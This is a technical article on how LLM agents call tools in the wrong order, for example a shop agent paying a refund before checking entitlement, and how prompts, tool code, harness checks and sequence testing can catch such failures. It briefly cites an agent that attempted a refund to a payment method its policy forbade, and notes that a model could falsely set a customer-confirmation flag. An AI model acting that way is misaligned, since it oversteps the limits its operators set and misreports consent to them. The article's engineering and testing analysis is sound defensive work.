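# Failures in the order of tool calls by LLM agents

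## How an agent chooses its tool calls, and what an order rule is

A large language model (LLM) acts as an agent when it runs in a loop where it can call tools, read their results and choose the next step. A tool is an ordinary function that a developer has made available to the model, such as a database lookup or a payment. A tool call is a request by the model to run a named function with given arguments. An order rule requires some calls to come before others. An order failure is a run in which each call is valid on its own but the sequence breaks an order rule.

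A customer writes to an online shop that the headphones from order 7731 have stopped working and that she wants her 180 euros back. The shop's LLM agent looks up her account and the order, pays the refund, and then checks whether she is entitled to one. She is not, because the return period ended twelve days ago, but the money has already been sent. Every function worked, including the check, and the payment went to the right customer, in the right amount, for an order that exists. The mistake was running the check after the payment instead of before it.

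### The running example

The shop's agent has five tools:

| Tool | Arguments | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `find_user` | e-mail address | the user's id |
| `get_order` | order number | items, price, purchase date |
| `check_entitlement` | order number, user's id, purchase date | "entitled", or "not entitled" with a reason |
| `issue_refund` | order number, amount | confirmation of payment |
| `send_notice` | user's id, order number | an e-mail to the customer confirming the refund |

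`check_entitlement` is the entitlement check, a call that establishes whether this person may have this action on this order. An order rule is a requirement that one call or event come before, or after, another, and the shop has these:

- `find_user` and `get_order` come before `check_entitlement`.
- A successful `check_entitlement` for the same order comes before `issue_refund`.
- `issue_refund` comes before `send_notice`.

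A check is successful only if it returns "entitled"; one that runs without error but returns "not entitled" does not count. The rules restrict only the later call. After a successful check, the agent does not have to issue a refund, since the customer may accept a repair instead. But a refund without a successful check before it breaks the rule, even if the agent runs the check afterwards.

The refund rule can be stated exactly using the trace, which is the ordered record of the messages, tool calls, arguments and results in one run. The trace is a list of events e₁, …, eₙ, in which a call and its result are separate events. It satisfies the refund rule if every call eⱼ of `issue_refund` for an order *o* comes after an event eᵢ (i < j) in which `check_entitlement` returns "entitled" for the same *o*. The earlier event must be the result, not just the call, and this distinction matters when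 an agent makes several calls at a time.

The rule is a proxy for a precondition, which is something that must be true before a call for the call to be permissible or correct. The precondition of a refund is that the customer is entitled to it. If the agent issues a refund without checking and the customer happens to be entitled to it, the precondition holds but the run still breaks the order rule.

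The rules in the list don't fix whether `find_user` or `get_order` goes first. They form a partial order, which means they fix the order of some pairs of calls and leave the other pairs free. The business decides which pairs are free, and this can't be worked out from the functions themselves. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a retail policy under which the agent must identify the customer before doing anything else. The policy comes from τ-bench, a test suite in which a second language model plays the customer. In one of its cases, a customer wanted to return a digital camera and gave an order number. The agent immediately fetched the order and disclosed its details without first identifying the customer. In the shop of the running example, fetching the order first would be fine.

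### The agent loop

The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It runs the tool calls and returns their results, because the model "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. For the refund, the loop goes like this.

1. The harness sends the model a request. It contains the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the name, description and argument schema of each tool, and the history so far, which at this point is just the customer's message.
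2. The model produces text. Part of that text can be a structured call: the name `find_user` and a small object with the customer's e-mail address in it.
3. The harness reads the call out of the response, runs the function and gets back an id.
4. The harness adds the call and its result to the history and sends everything again. The model now produces its next call with the id in front of it.
5. This repeats until a response contains no call. That response is usually the answer to the customer.

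At each turn, the model chooses the next call from the text it has received, so the order of calls in a run results from these separate choices rather than from a stored plan that the harness executes. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the tool definitions also reach the model as text, which the provider inserts into the system message in a syntax the model was trained on. The model doesn't receive the tool's code. A developer who reads the code of `issue_refund` may see that it performs no checks itself, but the model receives only the tool's name, a short description and the list of arguments.

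The history in the request can also differ from the trace. OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* (about May 2025) recommends replacing irrelevant old tool results with a summary when the list grows long. A careless summary could omit the negative result of the entitlement check. The trace would still contain that result, but the model would choose its next call without it.

Kamath and colleagues write the loop down as a triple: a model L, which maps a string to a string; a tool runner T; and a runtime R, which picks calls out of the model's output and appends tool outputs to its next input. (T and R together are roughly the harness and the tools behind it.) The tool runner is a function

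(state, tool, arguments) → (output, new state)

and this shows where order can enter. A call may change the state that a later call reads. If an agent writes a file into a directory and only afterwards creates the directory, the write fails, because the state it needed was not there.

The refund case is different. Suppose the check looks only at the purchase date and the customer's account. Then the check and the refund give the same outputs and leave the same balance in the shop's books in either order, so the two calls commute in terms of state. Order still matters because the agent should use the check's output to decide whether to issue the refund, and it can't do that once the refund has gone out. We can call the directory case a state dependency and the refund case a decision dependency. Violating a state dependency tends to produce an error message, but violating a decision dependency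 usually doesn't, which causes most of the trouble with order failures.

### Several calls in one turn

A single response can contain more than one call, and these are known as parallel calls. Claude models from Claude 4 onward make them by default when a request benefits from several tools. According to Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, the interface prescribes no order, so the developer can have the harness run the calls at the same time, one after another as they appear, or in some mixture. Calling `find_user` and `get_order` in parallel has only advantages, because both only read data and neither needs the other's result.

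Suppose the model puts `check_entitlement` and `issue_refund` into one response. Under the definition above, this is an order failure even if the check later comes back positive, because the model wrote the refund call before the trace contained an "entitled" result.

The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* described the calls in one turn as unordered and noted that Claude might occasionally batch calls that depend on each other, such as a create followed by an update of the same resource. It advised running all the calls anyway. If a call fails because a prerequisite is missing, the harness returns the natural error message and the model reissues the call on a later turn. This is sensible for state dependencies and adds little work, but it doesn't help with the refund, because `issue_refund` does not fail when the check is missing.

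The current version adds another strategy, which runs a dependent batch in sequence and stops at the first failure. *Tool Executors*, from the documentation for the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, also describes a sequential mode for cases where tool order matters. But a harness that stops only on errors will still pay the refund after a check returns "not entitled", because that is a correct answer from a tool that worked. A developer would have to make the tool report the negative answer as an error, or make the harness check the answer.

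Both OpenAI and Anthropic let a developer turn off parallel calls, which limits the model to at most one call per response in the normal mode. The model can then read the result of the check before it pays, but it can still pay before it runs the check.

### Where the order comes from

This is a definition of the refund tool in the format of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard through which servers offer tools to models:

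```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Pay back the price of an order.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

It follows the weather example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026). The standard also allows a few more fields: a display title, icons, a schema for the output, and annotations about the tool's behaviour, which a client must treat as untrusted unless the server is trusted. None of these fields is meant to specify which calls must come first. OpenAI's format is similar, with a "strict" setting that makes the model's arguments adhere to the schema. This setting doesn't prevent the model from calling a refund tool before making any checks.

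The order therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as the prompt. OpenAI warned in its 2025 guide that o3 and o4-mini could make mistakes in the order of tool calls, and recommended writing the order out. For refunds, it suggested four numbered steps: confirm delivery, check the refund policy, create the refund, and notify the user. Both models are now old, so the warning isn't evidence of how often current models make these mistakes. But the order still has to come from outside the tool definitions, because their format has not changed.

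Data dependencies also determine some of the order. `check_entitlement` takes a user's id, which an agent can normally get only by calling `find_user`. The Model Context Protocol relies on this too. For example, `create_basket` returns an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, which `add_item` takes as an argument. A model is very unlikely to guess the identifier, so it calls `create_basket` first.

A data dependency does less to keep calls in order when the model can find a plausible value elsewhere. `check_entitlement` also takes the purchase date, and if the customer has written "I bought them on 3 May", the model can fill that in and skip `get_order`, because the schema accepts any string. `issue_refund` takes an order number and an amount, which may both be in the customer's first message. No data dependency connects it to `check_entitlement`, so the rule that protects the money, that the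 check must come before the refund, has the least support from the data of any rule in the example.

The rest comes from training. For a few common tools, such as the shell and the text editor, Anthropic has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with those exact definitions, and says that Claude calls them more reliably as a result. Claude has had no such training on a shop's own `check_entitlement` tool. It has presumably seen many descriptions of refund procedures in which somebody checks entitlement first, and this will often be enough for it to get the order right. A practitioner's post on tianpan.co, *Tool Call Ordering Is a Partial Order, Not a Set*, claims that when tools have names similar to those in public datasets, models tend to call them in the order common in those datasets. This is plausible, but the post gives no measurements to support it.

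### Why the order can change

A model generates text in small pieces called tokens, drawing each one from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. It chooses the name of the next tool in the same way. Suppose that after `get_order` the model calls `check_entitlement` with probability 0.98 and `issue_refund` with probability 0.02 (the figures are invented). The agent will look correct to anyone who watches a few conversations, but about 200 of 10,000 customers will get a refund before the check. As Kamath and colleagues note, commercial providers do not expose the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so developers have to estimate the 0.02 by running the agent many times and counting how often it issues the refund first.

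The distribution depends on all the text in the request, so an edit anywhere in the prompt can change it. OpenAI describes tool-calling behaviour as "emergent and prompt-sensitive". In one of its tests, the model scored 6% higher on tool-calling accuracy when a search tool's description put the most important rules first than when a wordier version buried them. The test covered the use of a single tool, so it shows that wording has an effect, but not that it changes the order of calls to several tools. Edits made for other reasons can also matter. For example, one prompt line that Anthropic suggests for speed tells the model to "err on the side of maximizing parallel tool calls". The line covers only independent operations, but the model has to judge which operations are independent, so a developer who adds it may make the model more likely to send a check and a refund in the same batch.

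A new model has a different distribution over tool calls, even with the same prompt. In mid-2025, Anthropic's *Choosing a model* noted that Claude Sonnet 3.7 might be less likely to make parallel calls, while the Claude 4 models made them readily. A team that switched from Sonnet 3.7 to a Claude 4 model could have seen calls that used to come in separate turns arrive in the same turn, without changing its own code.

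### Where an order rule can live

A developer can write the refund rule in the prompt, a tool's description, the tool's code or the harness. This choice greatly affects what the rule guarantees, even when the wording is almost the same.

An order rule in the prompt makes the correct order more likely, often much more likely, but doesn't guarantee it. For the coding agent that writes files into missing directories, OpenAI found that one added sentence "will usually suffice". Kamath and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a retail policy in its system prompt that required refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. When a simulated user who had paid by credit card demanded the refund to a PayPal account, the model attempted it. That rule concerns an argument of a tool call rather than the order of calls, but an order rule in the prompt reaches the model in the same way and is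 no more binding.

A rule in the tool description is also text in the model's input, so it too makes the correct order more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Its practical advantage is that every agent that uses the tool also receives the rule. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a file tool's description tells the model to first use another named tool to check that the directory exists. Practitioners disagree about whether order rules are better placed in the developer's prompt or in the tool descriptions. OpenAI puts preferences about order in the prompt. In a thread on its community forum, *Parallel tool calling where there is an ordering dependency*, a developer argues for keeping all such guidance in the descriptions. For instance, the second function's description could forbid calling it until the first has returned a result. Neither OpenAI nor the developer compares the two approaches.

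If the code for `issue_refund` looks up the entitlement itself and returns an error when there is none, no sequence of calls through that tool can pay an unentitled customer, whatever the model or the prompt. The Model Context Protocol counts violations of business logic as tool execution errors, so the model can read the error and run the check. A developer can also remove the need to order the calls by merging them into a single `check_and_refund` function. OpenAI advises this for functions that always run one after the other.

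Alternatively, the developer can turn the order rule into a data dependency by making `issue_refund` require a code that `check_entitlement` returns. The refund tool must still verify that the code is genuine and belongs to the order being refunded. Under the standard's guidance for authenticated servers, such a handle is "a name, not a capability", and the server should check the caller's authorisation on every call.

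A tool can guarantee that an order rule is followed only if it has the information needed to check the rule, and a server receives only the calls sent to it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol, so a refund server cannot assume that an earlier call on the same connection belongs to the same conversation. It needs a database record or an argument to link the calls. A rule such as "the customer must have confirmed the amount" depends on a message that the refund server never receives. Some tools also belong to other companies, which will not rewrite them to enforce one shop's rules.

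The harness has access to the messages and the calls it runs, and it can block a call before executing it. If the trace contains no positive check, for example, the harness can hold back a refund call and return an explanation instead. AGENT-C, the system of Kamath and colleagues, does this using formal rules. Before a tool call runs, it tests whether the trace with that call added would still satisfy every rule. Its version of "identify the customer first" requires that an earlier `find_user_id_by_email` call found a user, that the order exists, and that this user owns it. If the rule required only that the earlier call had been made, a caller could identify himself truthfully and then read another customer's order.

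A milder method is to withhold the refund tool until the check has succeeded. OpenAI lets the developer restrict each request to a subset of the tools. Under the Model Context Protocol, the server that provides the tool cannot withhold it this way, because its list of tools must not change as a side effect of other requests on the connection. A harness might also force the model to call a particular tool at each step, but Anthropic's recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, do not support that setting.

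A harness guarantees that no call passing through it breaks a correctly written rule. It can't check calls that bypass it. For example, web search and code execution can run in a loop on Anthropic's own servers, and the developer's application receives a record of what ran only afterwards. A human who approves each payment can also block a call before it runs, and the protocol recommends having one. But if the approval screen shows only an order number and an amount, the human can't tell whether a refund comes before or after the check.

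### Other faults that look similar

An agent can fail even when its calls are in the right order. It may pick the wrong tool, such as `send_notice` when the customer wanted a refund. It may pass a wrong argument, as in the PayPal case, where the call would have been wrong at any point in the run. Or a tool may break, as when the payment service returns a server error, and a different order would not have helped. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* distinguishes a broken tool from an invalid call, such as one missing a required argument. After an error message, Claude retries an invalid call two or three times with corrections before it apologises to the user.

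An order failure can begin with a wrong argument, so the two kinds of error are not always easy to separate. Suppose the agent checks order 7713 and then refunds order 7731. Both orders exist and each call is valid on its own, but the run is wrong because no successful check for the same order came before the refund. This is an order failure by the definition, and the rule includes the words "for the same order" to cover such cases.

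Broken tools and malformed calls produce visible errors, so the harness and model can react to them. The premature refund returns "paid", and whether anyone notices the mistake depends on what they check. A unit test runs one tool in isolation, with the surrounding state set up by the test, and all five tools here would pass theirs. An outcome check examines only the final state or final answer of a run. It catches the refund for the out-of-date headphones if its author has recorded that none was due, but it misses the lucky refund because the final state is correct. A trace assertion states a condition on the trace, such as "no refund before a successful entitlement check", and it catches both. Compliance, the degree to which a trace satisfies a stated set of rules, should therefore be measured separately from whether the customer ended up with the right amount of money.

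## Why tests of single tools say little about sequences

A unit test of `issue_refund` shows that the function pays correctly when its preconditions are already met. In a live run, the agent has to meet them with an earlier call, which it may leave out. Computer scientists have had a notation for preconditions since the 1960s.

### What one call needs from another

Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, described a piece of a program by what must be true before it runs and what is true afterwards. In the form that most authors now use, this is

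{P} C {Q}

The Hoare triple {P} C {Q} means that if the precondition P holds before the command C runs, then the postcondition Q holds once C has finished. *FM-Agent* (2026), a paper on verifying large programs using language models, explains that the caller must establish P and the function must then ensure Q. If the caller has not established P, the function does not guarantee Q.

Commands that run one after the other follow the rule of composition:

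if {P} F₁ {R} and {R} F₂ {Q}, then {P} F₁; F₂ {Q}

Two calls therefore compose only if the first establishes what the second needs. For the refund we can write down two triples:

- {order *o* exists} `issue_refund(o, a)` {the customer has received *a*}
- {order *o* exists and the customer is entitled to *a*} `issue_refund(o, a)` {the customer has received *a*, and the shop owed it}

Both descriptions are true of the same code. The tool's developer would probably write the shorter one, but the shop cares about the longer one, which is the only one that connects the refund to `check_entitlement`.

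Even if an agent calls `check_entitlement` before issuing a refund, the customer may not be entitled to one, because the check can correctly return "not entitled". An ordinary program handles this with a branch, `if result == "entitled"`, inside which the refund's precondition holds. In an agent, the model reads the result and chooses the next call, so neither the order of the calls nor the branch between them is in any tool's code.

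Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, apply Hoare's notation directly to agents. They give every tool a contract {Pₜ} t {Qₜ} and keep a table of facts outside the tools. A result enters the table only if it satisfies Qₜ, and the model can call a tool only if the table satisfies its Pₜ. For `issue_refund`, Pₜ could require an entry showing a positive check for the same order, but someone would have to write that requirement. Liu and colleagues took their tool descriptions from official documentation, and there is no reason for a payment function's documentation to mention one shop's return period.

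### What the fixture supplies

The part of a unit test that sets up the surrounding state is called the fixture. A test of the refund tool might look like this:

```python
def test_issue_refund():
    # fixture
    shop = Shop()
    shop.add_order("7731", price=180, bought=days_ago(3))

    # the call under test
    result = shop.issue_refund("7731", 180)

    # what should now be true
    assert result == "paid"
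    assert shop.refunded("7731") == 180
```

In the test of the refund tool, the order is three days old, so the refund is due and the test passes. But the refund is due only because whoever wrote the fixture chose a recent date. In production, the agent has to call `check_entitlement` to find out whether a refund is due, and it may fail to do so before issuing one. The test can't catch this failure because it assumes the refund is due.

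If the author changes `days_ago(3)` to `days_ago(400)`, the test still passes, because the function never reads the date. Whether this is a bug depends on what the tool is supposed to do. Its description is "Pay back the price of an order", and it did that, so a tester who goes by the description has no reason to expect an error.

The tests of the other tools have the same gap. The test of `check_entitlement` uses a customer id that the fixture created, and the test of `send_notice` starts after a refund that the fixture recorded. Five passing tests support the five triples separately, but they don't show that each call produces the state the next one needs.

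A test that involves several tools can have the same problem. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026), a paper from BMW and Amazon Web Services, distinguishes unit tests of an agent's components from integration tests of how the components interact. To make tests repeatable, it replaces the model with a mock that returns replies written in advance. If those replies call the check and then the refund, whoever wrote the test has supplied the order, just as the fixture supplied the state. Such a test can show that the harness runs the calls properly, but not that the real model would have chosen them. Because a mock does no planning, the test also can't show whether the model would fail to anticipate dependencies between tools, which the paper lists among the common causes of flawed plans.

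### Missing, unstated and outdated preconditions

How well a unit test works depends on where the precondition comes from. Unit tests work well when the precondition is part of the tool's own contract. For example, `get_order` needs an order that exists, so a tester can call it with an invented order number and expect an error. An agent that makes the same mistake in a live run gets the same error and can correct itself.

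Other preconditions, such as the entitlement rule, are business rules that don't appear in any tool's contract. A tester who checks the five contracts one by one won't find them.

A precondition can also become false between the agent's check and the action that relies on it. Security engineers call this problem time of check to time of use. Suppose the check returns "entitled" at 14:02 and the agent asks the customer whether she would prefer a voucher. She replies at 14:30 that she wants the money. Meanwhile, an employee at the shop's local branch has paid her in cash, and the agent now pays her again. A positive result for the same order came before the refund, so the trace satisfies the order rule and a trace assertion for that rule would pass. The rule of composition doesn't help, because it applies only if nothing changes R between the two commands. Hoare listed parallel execution among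 the areas that his rules did not cover.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for openings of this kind in AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. They kept the 66 ordinary tasks that need at least two calls and labelled them by hand. In 56 of them, a later call relied on something that an earlier call had read and that could have changed since. This count doesn't show how often the state actually changes between two calls. With GPT-4o, the two calls in the messaging tasks were 1.70 seconds apart on average. Fusing them into one tool cut this to 0.07 seconds. Rewriting the user's request to discourage vulnerable plans only reduced their number from 55 to 53. The 1.70-second gap is also relatively short, since an agent that waits for a customer's reply may leave hours between calls.

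Little other research examines the problem in agents. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only two papers on it. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies a narrower version within a single browser step, where the page changes after the agent picks its target but before the click arrives.

### The same failure for two customers

Two customers ask for 180 euros back. One bought her headphones six days ago and is entitled to a refund. The other is the customer whose return period ended twelve days ago. The agent makes the same calls in the same order for both:

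| Call | Order 7802, entitled | Order 7731, not entitled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `find_user` | id found | id found |
| `get_order` | 180 euros, bought six days ago | 180 euros, return period over |
| `issue_refund` | "paid" | "paid" |
| `check_entitlement` | "entitled" | "not entitled: return period ended" |
| Money the shop owed | 180 euros | 0 euros |
| Money the shop paid | 180 euros | 180 euros |

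Every call returned the correct result for its arguments, but both traces break the refund rule at the same point. Order 7802 still ended in the same state a careful agent would have produced, while the shop lost 180 euros on order 7731.

If an agent issues a refund before checking whether the customer is entitled to it, an outcome check detects the mistake only when the customer isn't entitled. Suppose the agent does this in 2% of runs, one customer in ten isn't entitled, and the mistake is equally likely with either kind of customer (all three are invented assumptions). Then 20 runs in 1,000 break the rule, but only 2 end with the wrong amount paid. If every customer in the test suite is entitled, no run ends with a wrong payment. Complaints are also unlikely to reveal the mistake, since a customer who received money she wasn't owed has little reason to write in.

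### When separate testing is enough

Researchers in formal testing have worked out when tests of the components make tests of the assembled system unnecessary. Van der Bijl, Rensink and Tretmans (2004), in *Compositional Testing with IOCO*, answer the question for a definition of conformance called ioco, short for input/output conformance. A specification here is a set of states, with the inputs and outputs that lead from one state to another. An implementation i conforms to a specification s if, after every sequence σ that s describes,

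out(i after σ) ⊆ out(s after σ)

Under this definition, the implementation produces only outputs that the specification s permits at that point, and silence counts as an output. The definition covers only sequences that s describes, so if s doesn't mention an input in some state, the implementation may do anything when that input arrives.

One example is a coffee machine with one component that takes coins and another that makes drinks. When something goes wrong, the drink component sends an error signal to the coin component. The coin component's specification doesn't cover error signals, and its implementation responds to one by paying back a euro. Each component conforms to its own specification, but the combined machine doesn't conform to the combined specification. After a one-euro coin and an order for coffee, the machine may output coffee or an error, while the combined specification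 permits only coffee.

*Compositional Specifications for ioco Testing* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2019) describes a vending machine whose user interface is specified so that the coin comes before the choice of drink. If somebody chooses the drink first, the specification allows any reaction. Leaving out an input in this way assumes that the environment will never send it at that point. A developer who writes `issue_refund` for callers that have already checked entitlement makes the same kind of assumption.

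Separate testing is sufficient if every specification says, for each state and each possible input, which responses are allowed. Testers call such a specification input-enabled. Van der Bijl and colleagues prove that under this condition

i₁ ioco s₁ and i₂ ioco s₂ together imply i₁ ‖ i₂ ioco s₁ ‖ s₂

where ‖ means that the components run together and exchange signals. Kanso and Chebaro (2014), in *Compositional Testing for FSM-Based Models*, prove a matching result for finite state machines, which have a limited number of states and answer each input with an output. They consider the condition hard to meet, because the range of possible inputs is usually too large. Daca and colleagues think it too strong for another reason, which is that engineers usually design a component for a restricted environment.

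A tester can fill the gaps in a specification mechanically by declaring every behaviour correct after an input it doesn't mention. The theorem then applies, but it guarantees nothing about the runs that matter here, because paying the money counts as correct after a refund call that the specification doesn't cover.

Kanso and Chebaro propose a way to avoid the condition. They take the specification of the whole system, keep only the part that concerns one component, and test the component against that part. In their example, a program uses a calculator to average students' grades. Someone who tests the calculator alone may test square roots and miss the additions and divisions of grades from 0 to 20 that the program depends on. They also blame the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 on a software component that engineers had tested only for Ariane 4.

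An LLM agent breaks several of these conditions. A tool's schema and description rarely specify what should happen for every call in every state, and the model can request any available tool at any turn, so the tool's developer can't safely assume anything about the caller. The model is also a component, and it has no specification in the required sense. An ioco specification can permit several outputs in the same state, so randomness alone would not be an obstacle. But conformance depends on everything the implementation can output, including a premature refund that the model produces in 2% of runs, and fifty test runs would miss that refund more than a third of the time.

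Agents can select tools and sources at runtime, so the system in use may differ from the one that testers examined. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, which reviews 240 documented testing practices and looks for the assumptions behind them. They add that outputs that are valid for each component may conflict once the components work together.

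Even complete specifications can allow tool calls in the wrong order. For example, the specification of `issue_refund` could be "If the order exists, pay; otherwise return an error," which gives a response for every input in every state. If the other specifications are equally complete and every component conforms, the theorem guarantees that the assembled system conforms to their combination. But if none of them covers entitlement, a system that issues a refund before checking entitlement also conforms. Somebody has to write the rule that the check comes first into the specification of a tool or of the whole system. If it is in the system's specification, Kanso and Chebaro's method would test the model against the permitted sequences of calls, which is already a test of traces.

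### Why this is not the multiplication of errors

A common explanation for failures in long agent runs is that small error rates compound. If all ten steps of a run must succeed, and each does so independently with probability 0.95, the run succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

Even if every tool always works, so that the product of their success rates is 1, an agent can still issue a refund before making the check that should come first. The product is the same in any order, so the formula can't distinguish a refund before the check from one after it. Retries and better tools raise the success rates, but they don't change which call the model chooses, and a perfectly reliable payment tool will still carry out a premature refund.

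We could define a successful step as one in which the model also chose the right call at that point. The 0.95 would then account for errors of order, but to measure it, a tester would need the order rules to know which calls were permissible at each point. The assumption that steps are independent is doubtful in any case. As Richard and colleagues note, each output in a chain becomes the next input, so variation measured on single outputs behaves differently along the chain.

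### Should every tool guard itself?

Many software engineers would say that the real mistake is in `issue_refund`, which ought to refuse unentitled customers itself. Its triple would then be:

{true} `issue_refund(o, a)` {if the customer was entitled to *a*, she has received it; otherwise no money has moved and the call has returned an error}

The precondition "true" always holds, so no earlier call has to establish anything. Two unit tests, one with an entitled customer and one with an unentitled customer, cover both branches. With a few more for the boundary cases, the tests would be about as good as those for any other function.

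This objection is correct for the entitlement rule, because the tool can read the purchase date and return period from a database. The guard also handles outdated checks if it reads the entitlement and records the payment in a single database transaction, and every other payment must go through the same process. A separate `check_entitlement` call can't do this.

Developers often don't build such guards, judging by how they handle model calls. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places in 40 open-source agent systems where a program calls a model and acts on the reply. For each place, one LLM agent derived the constraints the program should enforce, without seeing the code. Another extracted the constraints the code did enforce, and human reviewers checked the results. The programs checked something both before and after the call in 82% of places,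 but 63% of the expected constraints were unmet, and only 5.3% of places met all of theirs. The researchers then tested 60 mechanisms behind the more dangerous gaps. They could trigger 38 in a running system, and enforcing the missing constraint in code stopped all 38, which suggests that guards work where developers write them. The study covers the code around model calls rather than the code inside tools, so it is only indirect evidence about refund functions.

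A check inside a single tool cannot enforce some rules. For example, a refund tool cannot verify that the customer agreed to the amount before the refund, because it never receives her message. The developer can add a `confirmed` argument, and a unit test can show that the tool refuses when it is false. But the model fills in that argument and can set it to true without asking her. The unit test cannot catch this because the test itself sets the value.

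Rules that span several systems are also difficult. The shop may want to issue a refund only after the warehouse has received the parcel, but a logistics firm runs the warehouse system and a bank runs the payment tool. Neither tool can read the other's records. The shop could write a function that queries the warehouse system and then issues the refund, but a unit test of that function would need a mock warehouse system, and the test's author would write its responses.

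Whether a tool call breaks a cumulative limit depends on what the agent has already done. If the shop allows 300 euros in refunds and vouchers per customer per month, a refund of 180 euros and a voucher for 150 are each within the limit but together exceed it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) treats a travel budget of 2,000 euros this way, as a condition on the total at every moment of the run rather than a cap on each payment. If all the tools shared a ledger, each could check the total, and unit tests could then cover most of the rule. But if somebody later adds a tool for goodwill credits that doesn't write to the ledger, the agent can exceed the limit while the older tools still pass their tests.

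## How many sequences there are, and how far tests can cover them

Tests of single tools provide little information about the order of calls. A tester can run a handful of tools in every order, but this soon becomes impossible as the number of tools grows.

### Counting the sequences

The shop's agent can call each of its five tools exactly once in 5! = 120 orders. The shop's rules permit two of them: `find_user` and `get_order` in either order, followed by `check_entitlement`, `issue_refund` and `send_notice` in that order.

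The agent can also stop early, for example if the customer accepts a repair. There are 326 sequences that use each tool at most once, including the one with no calls. Of these, 11 follow the rules if the check returns "entitled".

Many agents have more tools than this, and they can call the same tool repeatedly. For 15 tools the numbers are:

| Sequences | Calculation | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
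| Ordered pairs of different tools | 15 × 14 | 210 |
| Ordered triples of different tools | 15 × 14 × 13 | 2,730 |
| Orders that use every tool once | 15! | about 1.3 × 10¹² |
| Ten calls, with repetition | 15¹⁰ | about 5.8 × 10¹¹ |

Running the ten-call sequences alone would take about 18 years at a thousand runs a second. These figures count only the names of the tools. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each tool has four plausible sets of arguments, the shop's database can start in eight relevant states, and the customer can reply in three ways at each of four points. There are then 60¹⁰ × 8 × 3⁴, or about 4 × 10²⁰, different ten-call runs. Even that is too low, because customers write free text rather than choosing from three replies.

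Testers of ordinary software also face a large number of possible behaviours, but they can test a sample instead of listing them all. As Richard and colleagues put it, this requires a space of behaviour that testers can divide up or bound well enough for the sample to represent the whole. Agents meet this condition less well, partly because they keep context from one session to the next. How much a test suite shows therefore depends on which runs the tester can justifiably treat as equivalent.

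### What reduces the number

The shop's partial order lets only one of the ten pairs of tools run in either order, and a tester can treat the two permitted sequences as the same correct result.

Excluding invalid and redundant orders often leaves too many to test. *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing* (Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues, 2012) describes a test in which someone boots a system, opens an application, runs a scan and connects five peripherals. These eight steps have 40,320 possible orders. The application can't open before the system boots and the scan can't run before the application opens, which leaves one order in six, or 6,720. Some of those are redundant, since the order in which the tester connects devices before booting makes no difference. Merging the redundant orders leaves 5,056 by my count, while Kuhn and colleagues put the number of valid, non-redundant orders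 at around 7,000. Either number is far too large when a person has to connect the devices by hand.

Testers can merge orders that differ only by a swap of two neighbouring calls that commute. For `find_user` and `get_order`, this reduces the 120 orders to 96.

For agents, this method can hide the failure the tester is looking for. `check_entitlement` and `issue_refund` also commute in terms of state, so a tester who merged all such neighbours would group a refund before the check with a refund after it, and might run only the correct one. Merging is therefore safe only for calls with no decision dependency between them.

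A tester can also group histories by the facts they have established. The shop's rules depend on four facts: whether the agent has found the user, fetched the order, received a positive check and paid the refund. As long as a run for one order follows the rules, only six combinations of these facts can occur. With five possible next calls for each combination, there are 30 cases, and 12 of them break a rule. The first violation in a run of any length must be one of these 12, so a developer who enforces the rules in the harness can test the enforcement code with 30 short tests.

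This grouping is exact for the rules but not for the model, because the model chooses its next call from the whole text of the request. For example, the probability of a premature refund can differ between a calm conversation and an angry one, even if both establish the same facts.

### Sequence covering arrays

Even when a tester can't run every order of 15 tools, a small set of tests can include every order of any two or three of them. There is some reason to expect these tests to find most failures. According to *Testing Event Sequences*, a page by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reviews of failure reports found that failures generally depended on whether one event happened before another, though not necessarily directly before it, as when a refund comes before a check.

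Kuhn and colleagues call such a set of tests a sequence covering array. Each row is an order of all *n* events, and every ordered selection of *t* different events appears in at least one row, possibly with other events in between. For *t* = 2, two rows are enough: any order and its reverse. For *t* = 3 and five events, NIST publishes an array with eight rows. Here it is with the shop's tools as the events, where U is `find_user`, O is `get_order`, C is `check_entitlement`, R is `issue_refund` and N is `send_notice`:

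| Row | Order of calls | First call that breaks a rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | U O C R N | none |
| 2 | N R C O U | N |
| 3 | O U N R C | N |
| 4 | C N U O R | C |
| 5 | R N U O C | R |
| 6 | C R O U N | C |
| 7 | U N C R O | N |
| 8 | O R C N U | R |

Rows 1 to 6 contain U, C and R in the orders UCR, RCU, URC, CUR, RUC and CRU, which are all six possibilities. The eight tests also contain every order of the other nine groups of three, so they cover all 60 ordered triples.

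Only row 1 follows the shop's rules. The other seven can be used to test whether the tools or the harness block a wrong call. The tester has to supply any missing data, such as the user's id in row 4, where the check comes before the lookup. If the harness blocks the first call and the test stops there, the rest of the row remains untested.

The arrays grow slowly with the number of events:

| Events | All orders | Tests for every triple | Tests for every quadruple |
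| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 120 | 8 | 29 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 14 | 72 |
| 15 | about 1.3 × 10¹² | 18 | 108 |
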